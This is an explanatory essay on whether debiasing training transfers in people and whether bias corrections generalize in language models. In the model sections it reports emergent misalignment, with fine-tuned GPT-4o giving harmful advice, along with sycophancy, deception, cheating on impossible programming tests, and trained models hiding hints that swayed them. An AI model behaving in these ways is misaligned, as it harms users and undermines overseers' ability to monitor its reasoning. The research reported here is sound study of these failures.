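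Music lessons look better than video games in the first column, so a parent might reasonably choose music. Sala and colleagues tested whether such differences are real by comparing how much the ten averages vary with how much they would vary through sampling error alone:

true variance = observed variance − variance expected from sampling error = 0.00129 − 0.00235

A variance can't be negative, so the estimate is set to zero. On this evidence, the gap between 0.19 for music and 0.04 for video games is no larger than we would expect by chance, and 0.12 is the best estimate for both.

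By the same calculation, sampling error should give the second column a variance of about 0.003, but the observed variance is 0.00014, less than a twentieth of that. Ten independent estimates would almost never agree so closely by chance, so the correction for publication bias may have pulled them together. The data still give good reason to think that far transfer is very small, but the close agreement among the estimates makes the result look more precise than it is.

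### Longer training and better programs

The most common reply to Owen and colleagues is that their participants were healthy and trained for only about four hours in total. *Training to Improve Language Outcomes in Cochlear Implant Recipients* makes this point and argues that most of the evidence shows a benefit for children. The short training time is a fair criticism of the Owen experiment, but *Training Working Memory for Two Years* tested 40 hours of practice and found no transfer to intelligence. In the table, far-transfer effects fall to zero for children, as they do for the other groups.

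*A Large-Scale, Cross-Sectional Investigation Into the Efficacy of Brain Training* (Hampshire, Sandrone and Hellyer, 2019) compared people who had chosen to use brain-training programs with people who hadn't. Among 60,222 people, the users did no better at working memory, reasoning or verbal tasks, however long they had been using the programs. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because people worried about their memory may be more likely to buy such a program.

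A more serious reply is that averages hide the programs that work. In 2019, a group of 48 researchers led by Shawn Green argued that each type of training will have its own pattern of effects. *Training Willpower* lends this some support, since 4 of the 16 meta-analyses it lists found significant far transfer and 10 found near transfer. Gobet and Sala answer that researchers should test for differences between programs before assuming them, and that the variance calculation found none. That calculation can miss small differences, and it is weak evidence about chess, where only three samples had active controls. If any of the ten categories includes programs with large effects, they must be rare, because otherwise they would noticeably raise the category's average.

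Recent studies of older adults have mostly found the same pattern. In 2025, *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?* reported a randomized trial in which 103 healthy older adults used either a brain-training app or an active control program for three months. App users improved on every task they had practiced, but they improved no more than the control group on any other task, related or unrelated.

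*Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults*, published in October 2026, combined trials with people who had mild cognitive impairment. The average far-transfer effect across eight trials was 0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.35 to 0.81. One trial reported an effect of 1.97, and the other seven average about zero if all eight count equally. Near transfer had also disappeared in the four trials that tested it at least 12 weeks after training ended (−0.07).

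### The ACTIVE trial

The strongest apparent exception is ACTIVE, an American trial that began in 1998 with 2,802 older adults. Researchers randomly assigned them to memory, reasoning or speed training, or to a control group that had no contact with the trainers. *Chronic pain and subjective memory problems are dynamic risk factors* describes the program as ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five to six weeks. The researchers also offered booster sessions about one and three years later to a randomly chosen subset of the people who had completed at least eight sessions.

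The memory group learned mnemonic strategies, and the reasoning group learned to solve problems with serial patterns. The speed group practiced a visual task. KIOS's *This form of mental exercise may cut dementia risk for decades* (2026) describes the current commercial version, in which a car or truck flashes in the center of the screen while a road sign appears near the edge. The user has to identify the vehicle and remember where the sign was. With practice, the vehicles become harder to tell apart and distracting objects appear.

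*Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years* (Coe, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used Medicare insurance records to see who was later diagnosed with dementia. People who had speed training and boosters were about 25% less likely to be diagnosed than the control group. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Cognitive processing speed training may have the potential to delay dementia* that memory training, reasoning training and speed training without boosters had no statistically significant benefit.

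This result is hard to dismiss as a placebo effect. The control group was passive, but feeling helped is unlikely to prevent diagnoses for 20 years. The memory and reasoning groups also had trainers, group sessions and reasons to expect improvement, so they serve as rough active controls. Selection could also explain the result, because only people who had stuck with the first sessions could get boosters, and they may be healthier than the average member of the control group. If that explained the result, though, boosted memory and reasoning trainees should have shown the same benefit.

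Luck is harder to rule out. Three kinds of training, each with and without boosters, make six comparisons. If no training had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would show a significant benefit would be:

1 − 0.975⁶ = 0.14

However, *Effects of Computerized Cognitive Training on Vesicular Acetylcholine Transporter Levels* reports that an earlier analysis, after ten years, linked speed training to 29 to 48% less dementia, depending on the hours of training. That analysis followed the same people, so it is not an independent replication. Also, a significant result for one group and a non-significant one for another don't establish that the two groups differ.

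Coe and colleagues measured diagnoses, not whether trainees reasoned or remembered better in daily life. Marilyn Albert, one of the researchers, suggests that speed training produces implicit learning, an automatic skill like tying a shoelace that lasts for decades. That could explain why the skill lasts, but not how it delays a disease. *Effects of Computerized Cognitive Training on Vesicular Acetylcholine Transporter Levels* lists other reported benefits of speed training, including 48% fewer at-fault car collisions. Driving requires people to notice things at the edge of their vision while watching the road, so the reduction in collisions may be nearer transfer than it first appears. In 2022, before the 20-year result, Gobet and Sala judged that ACTIVE had shown no compelling far transfer to cognitive tests or real-life skills.

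The 20-year result shows a benefit from one visual task, which is no evidence for a different program, particularly when two other programs in the same trial showed no clear benefit. Yet Cogmed, which sells working-memory training, cites the result in *Can 22 Hours of Cognitive Training Cut Your Dementia Risk* as a reason not to dismiss the whole field. A better test of speed training, a trial called PACT, is under way. According to Michigan Public (2026), it has enrolled about 7,500 people aged 65 and older, who are asked to complete 45 sessions over several years.

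### Practicing a capacity and learning a rule

Sala and colleagues conclude that the failure of trained skills to generalize is "an invariant of human cognition", which would mean that debiasing training also fails on problems people haven't practiced. But none of the programs whose results they combined taught people a rule for avoiding a particular error of judgment, so the conclusion goes well beyond their data.

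Capacity training and rule teaching transfer to new tasks in different ways. A person who gets better at the *n*-back task may have found a good way to group letters, which doesn't help with a puzzle about shapes. *Failure of Working Memory Training to Enhance Cognition or Intelligence* points out that near transfer can come from such a strategy or from an improved underlying skill, whereas far-transfer tasks share no obvious strategy with the training. We would therefore expect near transfer without far transfer if people mostly learned strategies and their capacities stayed the same.

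A rule such as "trust large samples over small ones" applies wherever someone draws a conclusion from a sample. To use it, the learner has to notice the sample and remember the rule. This is difficult, but it doesn't require greater intelligence or a larger working memory. In Thorndike and Woodworth's terms, the rule is an identical element that the teacher has chosen in advance.

The ACTIVE results don't count against teaching rules, even though memory trainees learned strategies, speed trainees practiced a task, and only speed training showed a benefit against dementia. Mnemonic strategies are for remembering things like lists of words, not for preventing dementia.

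Some claims for debiasing resemble those for brain training. A course that teaches people to seek evidence against a hypothesis may improve many decisions that involve testing one. If its designers also expect students to become less prone to anchoring, or "less biased" in general, they are hoping for a general gain from specific practice, and the record of cognitive training is a good reason to doubt them. Debiasing games teach explicit rules and also give players practice with feedback, so improvement is much more plausible on the kinds of problem the rules cover than on other kinds.

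The lesson about control groups applies to any kind of debiasing training. The average effect of classroom debiasing was 0.26. A placebo effect of 0.15 to 0.20, the largest that Gobet and Sala report for working-memory training, would account for more than half of that. Nobody knows whether debiasing lessons have placebo effects of that size. Extra effort might help less on debiasing tests, since a student who has never heard that small samples are unreliable won't learn it by trying harder.

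The same doubt applies to the HEC Paris experiment, because its untrained students were a passive control group. The trained students may have taken more care over the racing case simply because they had finished a game that was supposed to make them better managers. Adding a third group that played an equally long business game, with the same promise but no lesson on bias, would show how much of the 13-point difference came from the lesson.

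## Why would a language model generalize as people do, and why might it not?

People who take debiasing training usually improve most on the kinds of problem they practiced and less on other kinds, and they often miss a chance to use what they learned when nothing reminds them of it. Anyone who uses this record to forecast how a corrected language model will behave is arguing by analogy:

1. Debiasing training produces a typical pattern of gains in people.
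2. The pattern arises because people have to learn a rule, notice when it applies and remember it.
3. Language models learn from fine-tuning in a similar enough way.
4. Therefore, gains in corrected models will probably follow the same pattern.

The human pattern is fairly well established for unfamiliar kinds of problem, but for unannounced decisions it depends mostly on one study of business students. The explanation also has decent support, since a hint often lets people use a story they had failed to think of. Most of the doubt is about whether models learn as people do, because they could make the same mistakes and still respond differently to training.

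### Similar mistakes, perhaps for different reasons

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they have had every opportunity to pick up human habits of judgment. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested models for 32 biases, mostly by comparing answers to a neutral question with answers to the same question plus a biasing element. In the anchoring test, the model plays a manager who decides what share of some equipment to devote to a new procedure. The biased version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. If a model allocates 50% without this anchor and 70% with it, its score is:

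(70 − 50) ÷ 70 = 0.29

Scores run from −1 to 1. Zero means no systematic bias, and a negative score means the opposite of the human tendency.

On these tests, the models show some human biases but not others. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, three times on the Tulu-2 collection of conversations. Averaged over the three runs, six of the 32 scores reached 0.10 in the human direction, with the framing effect highest at 0.52. Five were −0.20 or lower, and the other 21 were between −0.10 and 0.10. Confirmation bias hardly appeared. These are small models by current standards, and a single type of question can't capture a bias as broad as confirmation bias. Still, researchers have to check the resemblance to people for each bias and each model.

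People and models could make exactly the same mistakes for different reasons. A person may stay close to an anchor because adjusting an estimate takes effort, while a model may do so because estimates in its training text tend to come after numbers of about the same size. In that case, more careful thinking might help the person but do little for the model.

Models also resemble people in relying on surface features. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on sentences about invented celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington directed a film called "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities, the name always came before the description. The test gave descriptions of these celebrities and offered four names for each, so random guessing would score 25%. The model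 scored close to zero because it always preferred names that had come after a description in training. The position of a name in the sentence outweighed what the sentence said.

A person who knew that Daphne Barrington directed the film could easily say who directed it. This model's failure to connect a sentence with its reversal is therefore different from people's failure to connect an army with a beam of rays. Surface features may limit transfer in models as they do in people, but the human record may still be a poor guide to which changes in a question will cause a model trouble.

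### Thousands of examples and no forgetting over time

The first *Missing* game gave players five practice questions, along with an explanation of each bias. Fine-tuning often uses thousands of examples without explanation, and nothing requires the model to learn the rule behind the answers. The model's correction could be narrower than a person's if the same shortcut works on all the examples, or broader if the examples are so varied that few test questions are really new.

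Fading also has a different cause in models, which lose what they have learned through later training rather than the passage of time. In an example from outside debiasing, *TurtleAI* (2026) fine-tuned models that handle both images and text to write programs that reproduce drawings. The fine-tuned models did clearly worse than the originals on two general programming tests. A bias correction could weaken in the same way when developers train a model in a new skill, and how much it weakened would depend on what the new training contains.

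### A lesson in the prompt or in the parameters

A model can also learn from examples or facts in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. When Lampinen and colleagues put the sentences about celebrities in Gemini's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them, the model answered the reversed questions almost perfectly.

Lampinen and colleagues found a smaller difference between fine-tuning and in-context learning with simple syllogisms about nonsense words. The model had to infer, for example, that all troff are yomp from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". Fine-tuning brought it above chance, but in-context learning worked much better. They suggest that word associations give the right answer for some forms of syllogism and the wrong one for others, so a fine-tuned model can answer some correctly without using logic.

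In a larger invented world of 110 categories, some categories appeared in training with only one fact, the group they belonged to, and the model had to infer their other properties from it. Fine-tuning did poorly on questions about those properties, and in-context learning did barely better.

Fine-tuning improved when the researchers added model-written rephrasings, reversals and inferences from the training sentences to the training data. It then often matched or beat in-context learning. This is a little like asking people to compare two stories before they try the radiation puzzle, because both steps bring out information that the original material only implied. This suggests that bias-correction examples in many forms should generalize better than the same number of examples in one form.

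These experiments used one model and mostly nonsense words. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They taught 18 open models artificial languages, which are sets of strings (of digits, for example) that follow a fixed grammar. A model passed the test if it gave correct strings a higher probability than strings with one error. Fine-tuning usually beat in-context learning on the language the model had studied. On related languages with one to five changed grammar rules, the two methods performed about equally, and both did well only on the closest language.

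Different tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Lampinen and colleagues tested what models could infer from facts, while Ghosh and colleagues tested whether they could recognize a pattern. Neither tested debiasing, but in both studies fine-tuning helped with fewer new questions than the models' performance on the trained material would suggest.

Human training partly resembles both fine-tuning and prompting. A course leaves lasting changes, as fine-tuning does, but a person can also recall the rule in words and follow it, much as a model follows a rule in its prompt. Unlike the model, though, the person has to think of the rule unaided.

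### When narrow training has broad effects

Cognitive training in people has almost never improved unrelated abilities, but fine-tuning a language model sometimes changes its behavior far outside the subject of the training. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on examples of insecure computer code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, for example by telling users to electrocute themselves. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

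Code isn't essential to the effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports similar results from fine-tuning on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, with 6,000 questions for each. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of harmful or incorrect material and tested them for eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training. Their measure divides the increase in bad behavior by the largest increase possible:

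shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

If bad answers rise from 20% to 60%, the shift is 0.5, because the rate rises by 0.4 out of a possible 0.8. The average shift ranged from 0.001 to 0.565 across models. For 12 of the 13 sets, the researchers also fine-tuned each model on the same questions with good answers, and those models changed very little. So the content of the answers mattered much more than fine-tuning itself.

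The extreme values are uncertain, partly because Domingues and colleagues ran each combination only once. The most affected model also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of general ability, which may explain some of its bad answers. The fine-tuning method was applied to only part of the least affected model, which may be why it hardly changed. Even so, the range is a reason not to expect all language models to generalize in the same way.

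Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, tested whether rewarding a model for beneficial behavior in one area improves its behavior in others. They trained a model with reinforcement learning, replacing 5% of the usual data with health conversations in which they rewarded beneficial behavior, and compared it with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training. The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health and significantly worse on one, with an average gain of 11.3 percentage points across all 19. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

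This is closer to the findings on human transfer than the insecure-code result is. The wider project targets traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk, which apply in any subject. Similarly, people who learned the law of large numbers from examples about measurable things could apply it to personal impressions. It would be more surprising if training against anchoring made a model more honest.

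Researchers disagree about why training on insecure code has such broad effects. One explanation is that the model already has something like a harmful character, learned from its original training text, and bad examples strengthen it. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that models largely identify the same training examples as harmful, but the most influential examples differ between model families and sizes.

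If the explanation is right, it could also account for the contrast with the celebrities. Learning a new fact about Daphne Barrington doesn't strengthen any existing tendency, so the fact stays close to the form in which the model learned it. Training that does strengthen an existing tendency can affect everything that tendency influences. A bias correction could have a narrow effect, teaching the model to ignore one kind of remark from users, or a broad one, making it more inclined to reason carefully whatever the user says. We couldn't tell which had happened from results on the trained questions alone.

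### Where a model's biases come from

A correction might also depend on where the bias came from. Models can differ in pre-training, fine-tuning data, and random details such as the order of the examples. Itzhak and colleagues separated these influences with a design they call cross-tuning.

The researchers fine-tuned two open models, OLMo and the 11-billion-parameter T5, separately on two datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which set the random details of training, for a total of 12 fine-tuned models. If the biases came from the fine-tuning data, OLMo and T5 should show similar biases after training on the same dataset. If the biases came from pre-training, each model should keep its own pattern of biases on either dataset.

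To compare whole patterns, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured how well the points formed groups. One of their measures is the silhouette score:

silhouette = (*b* − *a*) ÷ the larger of *a* and *b*

Here *a* is a model's average distance from the others in its group, and *b* is its average distance from the models in the other group. A score near 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and a score near 0 means models are, on average, about as close to the other group as to their own.

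| Models grouped by | Silhouette | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Chance | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Pre-training explains the pattern better than the fine-tuning data does. Itzhak and colleagues found the same in six versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned. This matters because OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in pre-training. They conclude that biases come mainly from pre-training. But a silhouette score of 0.104 is low, and models with different pre-training were only about 12% farther apart than models with the same pre-training, so pre-training is the larger of two modest influences.

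Scores for some biases also varied considerably by chance. OLMo's scores for negativity bias (giving too much weight to bad news) were −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10 after three runs on the same data. Averaging over runs and many biases makes the pattern clearer, but a single run is weak evidence about any one bias.

Fine-tuning may still be able to change a bias that originates in pre-training. Tulu-2 and Flan are general collections that teach models to follow instructions and don't target bias, whereas Chua and colleagues greatly reduced one bias with training aimed at it. The cross-tuning results also suggest that fine-tuning has considerable influence. One of the 32 biases is belief bias, judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On logically valid arguments, both models scored near zero before any fine-tuning. After their developers' fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored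 0.50. In the cross-tuning experiment, all six models based on OLMo scored negative and all six based on T5 scored positive, whichever collection they had trained on, but those based on T5 scored only 0.06 to 0.11. Pre-training seems to have influenced the direction of this bias much more than its size.

Korteling and colleagues similarly argue that human biases rooted in the brain's evolution will resist training. In both cases, the origin of a bias is a reason to test whether a correction lasts, but doesn't establish whether it will.

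If a bias originates in pre-training, a correction that works in one model may work differently in another. Fine-tuning may also only suppress the bias, and later training could bring it back. Itzhak and colleagues distinguish a "latent" bias inside the model from the bias in its answers, but they assume the latent bias rather than measure it.

Models pre-trained on the same data can still generalize differently. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) tested ten versions of each of two small Pythia models. The versions of each model differed only in the random seed used in pre-training. After fine-tuning on invented facts about people, cities and countries, they had to combine two facts they had learned separately. Scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.54 for the larger one. An experiment on one fine-tuned model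 is therefore more like a study of one participant than like the debiasing studies, which averaged over hundreds of people.

### Six predictions

These differences weaken the analogy, but predictions based on it could still be right. The table lists six such predictions drawn from the human record, each with a result that would count against it.

| Prediction for a corrected model | Human finding behind it | Result that would count against it |
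|---|---|---|
| Gains shrink with distance | Training often fails on unpracticed types of problem | The bias falls as much on new formats, domains and biases as on trained questions |
| Varied practice with feedback beats definitions | A one-sentence definition of a statistical rule achieved almost nothing | Fine-tuning on descriptions of the bias works as well on held-out tests as fine-tuning on varied, corrected examples |
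| Naming a bias does not prevent it | People who watched a video recognized biases better than players of a game but committed them more | Training a model only to recognize a bias removes it from the model's own answers |
| Unrelated biases and general ability stay unchanged | Cognitive training has almost no effect on distant abilities | Correcting one bias changes unrelated biases or general ability more than ordinary fine-tuning does |
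| Gains fade | Players kept about three-quarters of their improvement after two or three months | The correction survives extensive later training on other material in full |
| Uncued use shows less gain than cued tests | Far more people solved a puzzle after a hint | The gain is just as large when nothing in the task suggests a test or a bias |

The prediction that a correction weakens with distance from its training is firmer for new types of problem and for other biases than for new subjects. A short lesson on the law of large numbers helped people about equally in every domain on an immediate test, so a model's correction could reach a new subject at full strength without contradicting the human record, if the same rule applies there. Researchers would have to say before the test which biases share a rule with the trained one, because otherwise they could explain any result afterward.

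The human evidence is stronger for practice than for feedback, whose effect no experiment has isolated. Fine-tuning on corrected examples always supplies the right answer, so a fair test of the prediction about practice would mainly compare varied examples with uniform ones and with definitions, using the same amount of text for each.

The prediction that unrelated biases and abilities stay unchanged is the most likely to fail. Fine-tuning changed behavior outside its subject in the cases of emergent misalignment, the health experiment and the loss of programming skill, though none of that training was meant to correct a cognitive bias. Chua and colleagues' comparison model also became somewhat less biased after ordinary fine-tuning, so a change counts only if it is larger than the change in such a model.

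People and models lose their gains in different ways, so a match on the prediction that gains fade would be weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than a match on the other predictions. The content of the later training also matters. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained their models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers, which is a harsher test than training on unrelated material. The model that had learned beneficial traits in many subjects kept more of its good behavior than the comparison model did.

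### Similarity as a rival predictor

Suppose that a correction reduces a bias by 20 percentage points on the trained questions, 12 in a new format and 5 in a new domain. The human record predicts this kind of shrinkage. But we could also predict it without knowing anything about people, by assuming that a model does better on tests that more closely resemble its training data. Ghosh and colleagues' artificial languages are a clear example. They can be ranked by the number of changed grammar rules, and performance held up only on the one with the fewest changes.

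The human record therefore earns no credit for predicting shrinkage alone. It has to improve on a forecast from similarity, and researchers can check this by looking at what the forecast leaves unexplained:

unexplained gain = observed gain − gain predicted from similarity

The human record adds information if the gain that similarity doesn't explain is usually higher in tests with a cue than in tests without one. If this gain is the same in both, similarity is enough to predict how the model generalizes.

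However, similarity is hard to measure outside artificial languages. The number of words two questions share doesn't determine whether they need the same reasoning. Researchers who choose a measure after seeing the results can fit almost any result. Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements had the same weakness.

No single ranking of tests works for every model. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned seven models on a collection of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, then tested each model on seven other collections. One model reached 86.0% on one collection and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers then removed the part of each result that performance on the trained collection could predict and compared what was left. These adjusted results for two collections could rise and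 fall together in one model and move in opposite directions in another. A similarity score based only on the text would be the same for both models, so it couldn't explain that difference.

A better measure of similarity might compare what happens inside the model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded activations, the internal signals that a prompt produces in a network. Activations from before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be afterward. The changes that fine-tuning caused on training prompts also overlapped considerably with those on test prompts. If fine-tuning causes overlapping changes on questions as different as those about code and those about making money, this internal similarity could explain some of the broad effects that similarity of wording does not.

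Similarity could also account for some of the more specific predictions. Corrected examples resemble test questions more than a definition does, and varied examples are more likely to include one close to any given test question. Recognizing a bias is a different task from avoiding it, so similarity would also predict limited transfer from one to the other. A test with a cue may simply look more like the training. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to hold similarity constant. They could, for example, give a model the same untrained problem twice, once with a sentence saying that this is a test of judgment and once with a neutral sentence of the same length. Neither sentence should have appeared in training.

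Two weeks after Fong and Nisbett's lesson, people had kept their gain in the domain they had trained on but lost part of it in the other. Testing a language model for the same pattern would allow an even sharper comparison. The experiment would correct a bias using examples from one domain, measure the gain there and in a second domain, then fine-tune the model on material equally unlike both and measure both gains again. This later training doesn't change how similar the original examples are to either test, so similarity alone gives no reason for one gain to shrink by a larger proportion than the other. The human record predicts that the gain in the second domain will shrink more.

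## Does a model's correction hold when the wording, format or bias changes?

Debiasing training in people works best on problems like the practiced ones. Studies of consistency training offer the closest test of this pattern in language models. This method teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contains something that could bias it. Since 2024, researchers have tested models trained this way on new biases, new wordings and biasing remarks in new places.

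### Matching the model's own neutral answer

Chua and colleagues introduced the original method, bias-augmented consistency training, in March 2024. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to repeat its reasoning on a plain question when the prompt also contained a hint, such as a user's suggested answer. For example, the model wrote that oil spills reduce the nutrients available to plants, but when the prompt favored a different option, it wrote that oil breaks down and adds nutrients. The training teaches it to give the first explanation in both cases.

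Chua and colleagues used 10,000 of these examples, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions so the model would still follow instructions well. The hint had 64 wordings, written by GPT-4, and appeared in different places in the prompt. They chose the hinted option at random, so the hint was sometimes right and the model couldn't succeed by always avoiding it.

### What the other biases had in common with the trained one

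The transfer ratio of 0.80 for this experiment rises to 0.85 (11 ÷ 13 percentage points) after subtracting the effect of ordinary fine-tuning without hints. But the average for the untrained biases combines very different results. Most rows of the table below show how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt favored it. The rows for "Are you sure?" and for the order of two texts show how often the model changed its answer. Most rows are based on about 600 questions.

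| What biases the model | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user suggests an answer (the trained bias) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| A user asks "Are you sure?" after a correct answer | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| The same question appears earlier with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| A black square, which marked the right option in the examples, marks a wrong one | 52% | 34% | 21% |
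| The prompt includes an irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| In the examples, every good bet won and every bad bet lost | 34% | 33% | 25% |
| The conversation contains a wrong answer as the model's own earlier reply | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| The prompt includes an argument for a wrong option | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Two texts to compare appear in a different order | 51% | 48% | 49% |

Only the last bias showed no improvement over ordinary fine-tuning. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt contains no biasing text for the model to ignore. The method also can't train against this bias directly, since one text always has to come first and so no neutral version of the comparison exists. They suspect the argument for a wrong option remained so effective because the model copies the flawed reasoning, rather than just being drawn to one option.

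In Thorndike and Woodworth's terms, the identical element could be "ignore material that favors an option without being evidence for it". But this explanation came after the results, and it doesn't predict how much each bias improved. A planted earlier reply and a wrongly answered example both present a specific wrong answer as correct, much as the trained hint does. Yet compared with ordinary fine-tuning, consistency training reduced the bias from the planted reply by 22% and the bias from the wrong example by 64%. The effect of the irrelevant fact fell by half, although it doesn't recommend any answer.

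Most of these biases are also more alike than confirmation bias and anchoring are in people, because they involve misleading material in a multiple-choice prompt. The confirmation-bias test for *Missing* is a closer human comparison. Players improved about as much on question types the game left out as on those it taught. On that comparison, people and GPT-3.5 Turbo look rather similar.

### New wordings and new ways of answering

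Chua and colleagues also trained a model with only one wording of the hint. Its average bias on the untrained biases fell by 20%, compared with 37% for the model trained on varied hints and 12% for ordinary fine-tuning. Using one wording therefore lost about two-thirds of the benefit that varied hints had over ordinary fine-tuning. The human evidence on varied examples and a forecast based on similarity both predict such a loss.

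Another experiment changed the format of the answers. The model learned to resist hints in questions it answered directly, and was then tested on questions it answered by reasoning step by step. For types of bias not covered in training, bias fell by 30%, about four-fifths of the usual reduction.

The correction did not make the model steadier when someone reworded the question itself. Chua and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten versions of each of 600 questions, with no hints, and measured how much the answers varied:

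entropy = −Σ (*p* × log₂ *p*)

Here *p* is the share of the ten versions that got a particular answer. The entropy is 0 bits if all ten get the same answer and 1 bit if they split evenly between two. It averaged 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits after either consistency training or ordinary fine-tuning. GPT-4 scored 0.76, so there was room for improvement. These prompts had no hints, so the test didn't measure whether resistance to hints survives a reworded question. It does show that the model learned to ignore one kind of irrelevant detail without learning to ignore irrelevant details in general.

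### Later models and methods

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to four of Google's open Gemma models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and to Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode off. The models became less sycophantic without becoming less accurate on ordinary questions. This is near transfer, because the test used the same kind of hint as training, with new questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions.

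Irpan and colleagues also trained the models on answers that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written for the earlier experiment. These worked less well than each model's own neutral answers, except on sycophancy in the smallest model, where the two tied. In another method, they trained models to prefer their neutral answer to their biased one. This was extremely effective on the smallest model but was the least effective method on Gemini, so a ranking of methods on small models may not hold for larger ones.

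Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, introduced a method that leaves the wording of the answer free. The model answers each question many times with a hint and many times without it. Each answer to the hinted version then earns a reward:

reward = −(*p* − *q*) × (*T* − *p*)

Here *p* is the share of answers that follow the hint, *q* is the share that pick the hinted option when there is no hint, and *T* is 1 if the answer being scored follows the hint and 0 otherwise. If *p* is 0.40 and *q* is 0.05, an answer that follows the hint gets a reward of −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and any other answer gets −0.35 × −0.40 = 0.14. Both rewards shrink to zero as *p* approaches *q*.

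Imran and colleagues compared rate matching with the original method on two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B, which reasons before it answers. They trained each model to resist one bias, being swayed by arguments for a wrong option, and tested it on that bias and five others. The test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam and were much harder than the training questions. Both methods reduced the trained bias, but the original method reduced it more. On Llama, both also reduced the average of the five untrained biases by about the same amount. On GPT OSS, only rate matching reduced that average. The original method made GPT OSS significantly more likely to defend a wrong answer planted as its own earlier reply, in the only test with more than one turn of conversation.

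Some of the improvement may not show up on questions this hard. Before training, the two models got only 11% to 13% right, so they were often close to guessing. A model that guesses at random among five options will pick another option without the hint and the hinted option with it 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the time, even if the hint has no influence. But guessing can't easily explain why one method did better than the other on GPT OSS.

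The original method also made both models less likely to mention the hint when they still followed it. The method trains the model to reproduce reasoning from a prompt without a hint, and that reasoning never mentions one. Readers of the model's reasoning then get less warning that something has swayed the answer. Rate matching mostly avoided this side effect.

### Four methods on the same data

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compares four methods on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Two are the original method and rate matching. The other two work on a model's internal signals. One makes the activations match those from the neutral prompt, and the other does the same for attention, which determines how much each part of the text influences the others.

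The training used 1,213 questions in which a user suggests an answer. The test had 1,703 items, with the trained hint and five other kinds of biasing material. Gupta and colleagues took the questions that a model answered correctly on its own and measured how often it switched to a wrong answer when a hint suggested it. Before training, Gemma switched on 49% of these questions with the trained hint and 55% with the other material. Llama switched on 56% and 42%. The table gives the reductions in percentage points, with ratios calculated from the unrounded rates.

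| Method | Gemma: trained | Gemma: untrained | Gemma: ratio | Llama: trained | Llama: untrained | Llama: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 37 | 12 | 0.33 | 20 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Matching activations | 25 | 7 | 0.27 | 32 | 10 | 0.30 |
| Matching attention | 23 | 6 | 0.26 | 28 | 7 | 0.26 |
| Rate matching | 40 | 26 | 0.66 | 51 | 23 | 0.45 |

These ratios are all below the 0.80 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Unlike GPT-3.5 Turbo, these models were small, answered with a single letter, and saw the training hint only at the start of the prompt. We can't tell which difference mattered most.

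The high ratio for rate matching on Gemma is partly an artifact. After training, Gemma answered D to 54% of neutral questions, and a model that favors D will follow fewer hints toward other letters, whatever else it has learned. Once Gupta and colleagues allowed for this, rate matching did about as well as the original method on the untrained material for Gemma, but it still did better for Llama.

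Ordinary fine-tuning also changed how easily hints swayed the models. Training Gemma on its own neutral answers, without any hints, reduced the trained hint's influence two-thirds as much as the original method did. The same training made Llama more suggestible.

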